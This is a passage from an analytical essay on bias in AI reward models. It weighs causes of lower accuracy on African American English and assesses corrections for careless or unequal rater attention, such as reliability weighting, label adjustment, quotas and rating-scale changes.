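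This agreement may partly come from how the comparison works. If a question has two possible answers and a reward model scores them equally, its percentages are 50 and 50. A group that splits 55 to 45 then gets a match of 0.95, and a group that splits 80 to 20 gets 0.70. Reward models with no strong leanings would all match the most divided groups best, whatever those groups believe. Elle's tests for stereotypes gave less consistent results. Some reward models gave the highest reward to stereotyped statements more often than other models did. Adding a description of a demographic group to the question hardly brought the rewards closer to that group's opinions.

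Reward models for images show larger effects. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) took generated images of people from several racial groups and adjusted them to raise their reward, using prompts that did not mention race. Among images that had not shown a white person, an automatic classifier labelled 89% as showing one after adjustment with HPS, and 76% after adjustment with ImageReward, both popular reward models. Faces also tended to score higher for jobs done mostly by people of the same gender. Reward models may therefore favour what is common in their training data as well as what raters like.

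### What each cause predicts

Inattention is one of at least five possible causes of the dialect results. They predict different patterns:

| Cause | Accuracy when both answers are in the dialect | Reward for an answer in the dialect, compared with standard English | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters skim dialect text and choose at random | Lower | No consistent direction | Smaller reward gaps, which careful labels would restore |
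| Raters dislike the dialect | Little change | Lower on every topic | The same preference in the raters' own labels |
| The preference data contain little dialect text | Lower | No consistent direction | Accuracy rises as developers add dialect pairs |
| The reward model inherits a bias from pretraining | Lower if the original model handles the dialect badly | Depends on the original model | Different results from different original models trained on the same labels |
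| Software translates badly | Lower | Lower, but only in translated text | The same effect from errors in standard English |

More reward models gave higher scores than lower scores to tweets that people wrote in African American English. This is evidence against a general dislike of the dialect among raters, which should have lowered the scores. It is also evidence against raters skimming and rejecting any answer in the dialect, since that would produce the same pattern as dislike.

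Raters' tastes may still matter in particular data sets. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examined two collections of human choices between images, grouped by the activity shown. When one image showed a man and the other a woman, raters in one collection preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities, while raters in the other preferred the woman for 11 of 18. A split of 11 to 7 could easily be chance, and the images may have differed in quality. If these differences are real, the direction of a bias depends on who did the rating and what they saw, and a test that pools many reward models could miss the bias.

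Translation errors are the best explanation for the preference for standard English in the software-translated answers, since all 17 reward models showed it there but only six did with people's own writing. It is less clear whether errors also explain the lower accuracy, because Mire and colleagues measured accuracy only on translated text. Adding an equal number of errors to the standard English examples would help test this. Elle ran a similar control in 2026 on language models solving the reasoning problems themselves. Their accuracy fell by 3.1 points when the problems were in African American English, but by no more than 1.2 points when Elle scrambled some of the letters or translated the problems into another language. If reward models respond the same way, errors alone would not explain their lower accuracy.

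Rater inattention, scarce data and pretraining could each explain the accuracy results about equally well. Random skimming shrinks reward gaps without reversing them, so it lowers accuracy only when another error reverses the smaller gap. The average reward gap between better and worse answers in each dialect would be a more sensitive measure than accuracy, but Mire and colleagues don't report it. Smaller gaps would not prove inattention either, because a reward model may also give similar scores to answers it cannot tell apart.

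Mire and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how closely the reward models' training data resembled African American English. Average scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for texts people wrote in the dialect and 0.06 for ordinary RewardBench answers. The training data therefore probably contained very little of the dialect for raters to skim or dislike.

That makes scarcity a plausible cause, but the 17 reward models offer only a weak test of it. Among the 13 with public training data, accuracy fell slightly less for models whose data more closely resembled the dialect (a correlation of about −0.3). With so few models and such similar training sets, this could easily be chance.

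A reward model starts out as a language model, and it appears to keep some biases from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical preference labels. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and independence higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about love and relationships higher. The difference shrank early in training and then levelled off. With about 100,000 preference pairs, it largely disappeared between Llama and Gemma, but reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both.

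Christian and colleagues tested values rather than demographic groups, but pretraining could affect how reward models score dialect in the same way. In Elle's 2026 tests, nine language models that had only been pretrained all predicted African American English less well, giving each piece of text a probability about 43% lower, on average, than in the standard English version of the same problem. Two of the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested are listed as trained on the same preference data but started from different language models. On the texts written by people, the one built on Mistral scored standard English slightly higher than African American English, and the one built on Gemma scored it slightly lower. The two also differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

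Kumar and colleagues reached a different conclusion about identity markers. They found the bias in reward models built on seven language models and took this as a sign that it came from the preference data. But all seven had already been trained on large amounts of text, and they could have picked up similar associations from that text.

An experiment could isolate inattention by training two reward models from the same starting point on the same dialect pairs, changing only the labels. One set of labels would come from raters working as usual, and the other from raters who had to show that they had read both answers. Any difference between the models larger than the variation between repeated training runs would have to come from the labels.

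No such experiment has been published, but the results for two of the 17 reward models are suggestive. Both come from the research institute AI2 and learned their preferences only from UltraFeedback, a data set in which GPT-4, not people, judged the answers. Their accuracy fell by 5 and 6 points in the dialect, slightly more than the average drop. A drop of this size can therefore occur without human raters skimming the dialect, although GPT-4 had learned from people's ratings and may have passed on some of their habits.

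## Corrections for unequal attention and what each assumes

Every correction for careless ratings assumes something about why the labels went wrong, and most can do harm if the assumption is false. Researchers have usually tested these corrections by their effect on overall accuracy, and have seldom checked whether they help the group that received less attention.

### Weighting raters by reliability

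If a data set identifies its raters, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is while fitting the rewards. A common formula gives each rater $u$ a multiplier $\gamma_u$, so that the chance of choosing answer $i$ over answer $j$ is

$$P_u(i \text{ over } j) = \sigma(\gamma_u(s_i - s_j))$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the rewards of the two answers. The fitting procedure estimates the rewards and the multipliers in turn until both settle. Labels from raters with low multipliers end up with little effect. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove that this gives more precise rewards than treating all raters alike, provided that their reliability really varies and the formula is correct.

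CrowdBT (2013) instead assumes that a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with some probability and otherwise follows its exact reverse, so a probability of one half means random labels. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that CrowdBT also needs questions with known answers to get started. Their own method doesn't need such questions and uses the multiplier formula, with values from −1 to 1.

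Shejole and colleagues tested the new method and CrowdBT on 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. Unweighted rankings, which ignore rater reliability, ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.2% for each method. On a smaller set of judgements about how hard passages were to read, the figures were 68.0% for unweighted rankings, 69.6% for the new method and 70.0% for CrowdBT. Weighting may have added so little on the face data because its creators had already removed careless raters. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated careless and hostile raters, up to 44% of the total, the unweighted rankings became much less accurate, while the weighted ones declined less.

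Huang and colleagues used their reliability scores for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to train language models. Their method gives less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree, and drops pairs that it classes as ties. With a standard training method, the weighting raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most of their other comparisons improved too. But the method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote. Huang and colleagues regard the additional ties as ambiguous cases. However, a pair on which two groups have opposite tastes could look the same, and dropping it discards the evidence that the groups differ.

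### When dissent looks like carelessness

Suppose 80% of raters share the same tastes and always read carefully, and every pair has a reward gap of 2. The other 20% might share those tastes but skim half of the pairs and choose at random on those, or they might read every pair carefully but have the opposite taste on a quarter of them. Either way, they choose the majority's preferred answer 69% of the time. In general, a careful rater with the opposite taste on a share $d$ of such pairs agrees with the majority as often as a rater with the majority's tastes whose attention is $1-2d$.

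The table shows what happens when a developer fits the multiplier formula to each case, with the majority's multiplier set to 1.

| The other 20% of raters | Their multiplier | Reward gap, equal weights | Reward gap, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim half of the pairs | 0.40 | 1.68 | 2.00 |
| Read carefully, with the opposite taste on a quarter of pairs | 0.52 | 0.99 on those pairs | 1.43 on those pairs |

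Weighting corrects the skimmers' errors completely, but it also reduces the influence of careful raters who disagree with the majority. With $\beta$ at 1, a policy would give the minority's preferred answer to the disputed prompts 27% of the time under equal weights and 19% under weighting. A single number per rater cannot represent the difference between skimmers, whose mistakes are spread across all pairs, and dissenters, who disagree only on particular ones.

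If a group has the opposite taste on more than half the pairs, its multiplier can turn negative. Shejole and colleagues call a rater at −1 "adversarial", and their method counts such a rater's vote for one answer as evidence for the other. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that reversing every reward and every multiplier fits the labels equally well. The labels therefore don't show which of two opposed groups is the adversary. Methods favor the larger group because they assume that most raters are reliable. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same assumption about individual comparisons, and its penalty falls on "the minority that does not fit". Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their method to tasks where people differ in expertise rather than taste, such as judging how difficult a delivery route is.

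Removing raters altogether carries the same risk. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three filters on two data sets whose creators had already identified careless raters from attention checks and other evidence. The filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters, although 15% of raters in one data set and 19% in the other were careless. When they removed more, they often excluded people who merely disagreed, and the average label moved away from the genuine raters' average. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that standard agreement measures encourage such removals, because removing dissenters raises the score.

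Most of the careless raters in these data were statistically indistinguishable from the rest. Those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, instead of answering at random. A rater who always gives the most common answer often agrees with other raters, so a filter based on agreement tends to keep that rater.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) deals with dissent by letting each group have its own right answer to every question. In a simulation of 150 raters, a fifth of them from a minority, its estimates of reliability correlated with the truth at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one right answer for everyone. It was still less accurate about the minority's views than about the majority's. With five labels per question and raters assigned at random, about a third of questions get no minority rater. The simulation also assumed that careful members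 of a group always agree. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that some disagreement does not match any division of raters into groups, so a careful person who disagrees with their own group might still look careless.

Rater weights do little when attention differs by text group. If all raters skim pairs in a dialect, none stands out as less attentive. Giving more weight to pairs on which raters agree would reduce the influence of the dialect pairs. With five raters and a gap of 2, all five choose the same answer in 42% of pairs if attention is 0.9, but in only 16% if it is 0.5. Shejole and colleagues describe a formula called BARP, which includes a term for each rater's bias for or against a group of items. It can identify a rater who favours standard English more than others do. But if all raters share the bias, the labels look the same as they would if the dialect answers were worse.

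### Adjusting the labels

A developer who knows the attention $a$, and the probability $q$ that a skimming rater picks the better answer, can work backwards from the observed share $p$ to the share among careful readers:

$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{p - (1-a)\,q}{a}$$

If 69% of raters choose the better answer, attention is 0.5 and raters who skim choose at random, the corrected share is $(0.69 - 0.25)/0.5 = 0.88$, which restores the true gap of 2. Dividing by 0.5 also doubles the sampling error. With 100 labels, the margin of error grows from 9 to 18 percentage points, and the corrected share can come out above 100%, so a developer would need to pool many similar pairs. The assumed attention must also be accurate. In this example, using 0.4 gives a gap of 3.7, and using 0.6 gives 1.5.

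The developer could estimate attention from check questions. If careful readers always get them right and skimmers are right half the time, a score of 75% means attention is 0.5. Raters would have to treat the checks like any other pair, and the developer would need a separate score for each text group.

Some researchers model errors as flips, where a label records the opposite of the rater's real preference. Random skimming has the same effect as a flip rate of $(1-a)/2$, where $a$ is attention, or 25% when attention is 0.5. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates the rate from comparisons kept out of the reward's training, and notes that the rate can be identified from the labels only if it is below one half. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses training losses for which flips at any constant rate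 below one half don't change which reward function fits best. Both assume that the rate is the same for every pair. If it varies by text group, the symmetric losses in effect weight each group's pairs by the attention they receive, so a reward model that has to compromise between groups will better fit the group whose texts are read more carefully.

Horter and colleagues, who vary the multiplier from label to label, set it with an AI judge. The judge estimates the probability $D$ that the chosen answer reflects a known error of reasoning, such as the gambler's fallacy. The multiplier is then

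$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the probability at which it falls to one half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. The judge assesses the chosen answer and not just the question, so a rater who avoids the error on a tricky question keeps most of their influence.

In the main test, a model trained in the usual way on the mostly wrong simulated labels was right less than 2% of the time. The adjusted multipliers raised this to 68%, compared with 42% for the model before any of this training. The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each type of error. The trained model improved by more than 80 points on each of the 21 types that the judge recognised with over 85% accuracy, and by at most 1 point on the four that the judge could barely recognise.

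This method needs a judge that is more accurate than the raters. Such a judge is plausible for identifying fallacies but not for matters of taste, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism. They also left out examples of stereotyping, so their results don't show whether the method would help with bias against a dialect, which an AI judge might share.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) addresses misleading cues without judging individual labels. It estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change a reward model's performance on different parts of a test set, then uses the estimates to reweight the pairs so the model relies less on surface cues. To correct for dialect this way, a developer would need a test set in which the better answer is sometimes in the dialect and sometimes in standard English.

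### Correcting for who responds

Wang and colleagues try to work out what a user's silence means. For each answer, their method estimates the probability $s$ that a user likes it and the probability $t$ that a user who likes it reacts, for example by copying the text. If there is no reaction, the probability that the user liked the answer anyway is

$$\frac{s(1-t)}{1-st}$$

Suppose users like 70% of answers of a certain kind. If 80% of satisfied users react, silence lowers the probability of satisfaction to 32%. If only 2% react, it stays at almost 70%, because nearly all satisfied users are silent too. The reward model then learns from these probabilities.

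Wang and colleagues simulated reactions for three data sets with known ratings from people or AI judges. On the safety data, the corrected reward model explained 79% of the variation in those ratings, compared with 55% for a model that counted silence as dislike. On the hardest data set, the figures were 31% and 12%.

The proof that the method is unbiased requires the estimated probabilities to be right. This is difficult to check in real data, since a reaction rate of 1.4% could mean that 70% of users like an answer and 2% of those react, or that 35% like it and 4% of those react. The method also lets the reaction rate depend on the prompt and the answer, but not on the user's demographic group.

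Correcting for groups would require separate voting rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users in each group, because a single rate per group doesn't remove the bias. In the earlier example, 10,000 answers to the second group drew 70 upvotes and 90 downvotes, because satisfied users voted 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 3%. Dividing each count by its own voting rate gives 7,000 satisfied and 3,000 dissatisfied users, which is the true approval rate of 70%. Dividing both counts by the group's overall voting rate of 1.6% leaves approval at 44%.

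Survey researchers face a similar problem when respondents choose to take part and some answer carelessly. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) corrects opt-in surveys first for who took part, then for response errors that differ by age group. The second correction brought results closer to benchmarks, but it relied on other surveys for the size of the errors.

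### Changing the task

A bonus for passing hidden check questions gives raters a reason to read, but only questions with a clear right answer can serve as checks. Paying raters for agreeing with each other would avoid this limit, but it would be worse because minority raters would earn more by hiding their tastes. On the disputed pairs in the example above, a vote for the majority's preferred answer matches a randomly chosen rater 73% of the time, while a vote for the minority's matches 27%. Fleisig and colleagues note that genuine raters sometimes fail checks for innocent reasons, so a developer should compare failure rates between groups before removing anyone.

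Hiding a prompt's text group would make attention equal, because raters couldn't use the group to decide what to read, but it wouldn't necessarily make attention high. In the worked model, the gain from reading a pair was 0.21 for the group with 30% good answers and 0.13 for the group with 15%, and the effort of reading was 0.15 on the same scale. If raters see equal numbers of pairs from both groups and can't tell them apart, they expect a gain of 0.17 and read every pair. But if the effort were 0.18, they would read the first group's pairs when they could identify them and no pairs when they couldn't.

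Names are also easier to remove than dialect. A developer can replace a name in a prompt, although raters then can't judge whether the answer suits the person who asked. Removing a dialect means rewriting the text, which can introduce errors, and the labels would no longer measure the quality of answers in that dialect.

The evidence for changing the rating scale is stronger, though it comes from a different setting. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun and colleagues examined an online home-services platform that replaced five-star ratings with a thumbs up or down. The Institute for Gender and the Economy summarises the results. Before the change, customers gave racial minority workers an average of 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79. Because ratings affected pay, minority workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the change, both groups got a thumbs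 up around 95% of the time, and the pay gap closed.

The platform did not announce the change in advance, so customers could not react to the news. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, from Springer Nature Communities, suggests that a two-way choice makes customers focus on whether the work was good or bad, which leaves less room for subtle bias. The researchers' online experiments support this. Telling people to consider only whether the work was good or bad also led those with stronger racist beliefs to rate minority workers more favourably, even on a five-star scale. The study focused on male workers, and the researchers call for replication.

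This remedy changes how people express a judgement, but not how carefully they form it. A preference pair also offers two options, but unlike a thumbs up or down, it requires the rater to rank one of two good answers below the other. If two answers are equally good but a slight dislike of a dialect lowers raters' valuation of one by 0.2, they would choose that answer only 45% of the time. If a developer instead asked whether each answer was good, most raters would probably approve both.

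That would lose information, since approving both answers doesn't show which is better. The platform lost little because 85% of customers were already giving five stars, as Murray reports. A developer comparing two strong answers would lose more. Asking a yes-or-no question about each of several specific criteria would recover some of the detail, as the researchers suggest for ratings in general.

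### Quotas and experiments

A developer can also decide how many labels to collect from each group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) points out that uniform sampling leaves rare groups with too few labels for precise estimates. A group that makes up 5% of raters provides about 50 of every 1,000 labels, and with 50 labels the margin of error on its preferences is up to 14 percentage points. A quota of 500 labels would reduce that to about 4 points.

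The quota should count careful labels. If two rater groups provide equal numbers of labels but their attention is 0.9 and 0.5, the first group still has 64% of the influence. For a group of texts, adding more skimmed labels makes the estimate of the reward gap more precise, but the estimate remains too small.

Requiring equal average rewards for each group's answers is a worse policy than a quota of careful labels. Suppose good answers have a reward of 1 and bad ones −1, and the policy gives good answers to 60% of one group's prompts and 30% of the other's. The average rewards are 0.2 and −0.4. Adding 0.6 to every answer for the second group makes the averages equal but changes nothing in training, which depends only on the gap between the rewards for good and bad answers. Raising only the bad answers' rewards also equalizes the averages, but it shrinks the second group's gap from 2 to 1.14.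 With $\beta$ at 1, training would then raise that group's share of good answers from 30% to 57%, instead of 76%. The same problem arises in the patronizing equilibrium, where a quota weakens the reason to become qualified. A quota of careful labels is closer to the hiring quotas that lead employers to read more applications.

A developer, unlike one employer among many, can also experiment. It could take a random sample of each text group's pairs and have three people from the same rater group label each one, two of whom must show that they have read both answers. If skimming is random and all three have similar tastes, then

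$$\text{attention} = \frac{\text{agreement between ordinary and careful raters} - 0.5}{\text{agreement between two careful raters} - 0.5}$$

With a gap of 2 and attention of 0.5, two careful raters agree 79% of the time, and an ordinary rater agrees with a careful one 64.5% of the time. The formula gives $0.145/0.29 = 0.5$. With 1,000 pairs, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.1. The estimate would be too high if raters who skim followed a cue that usually pointed to the answer careful raters prefer. Because raters are compared only with others in their own group, tastes that differ from the majority's don't count as inattention.

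Such an experiment could also free a group from the trap in the worked model, where raters ignored pairs from a group with 15% good answers. One round of training on labels from raters who were required to read the pairs would double the odds of a good answer, raising the share to 26%. The gain from reading those pairs would then be 0.19, above the cost of 0.15, so ordinary raters would start to read them voluntarily.
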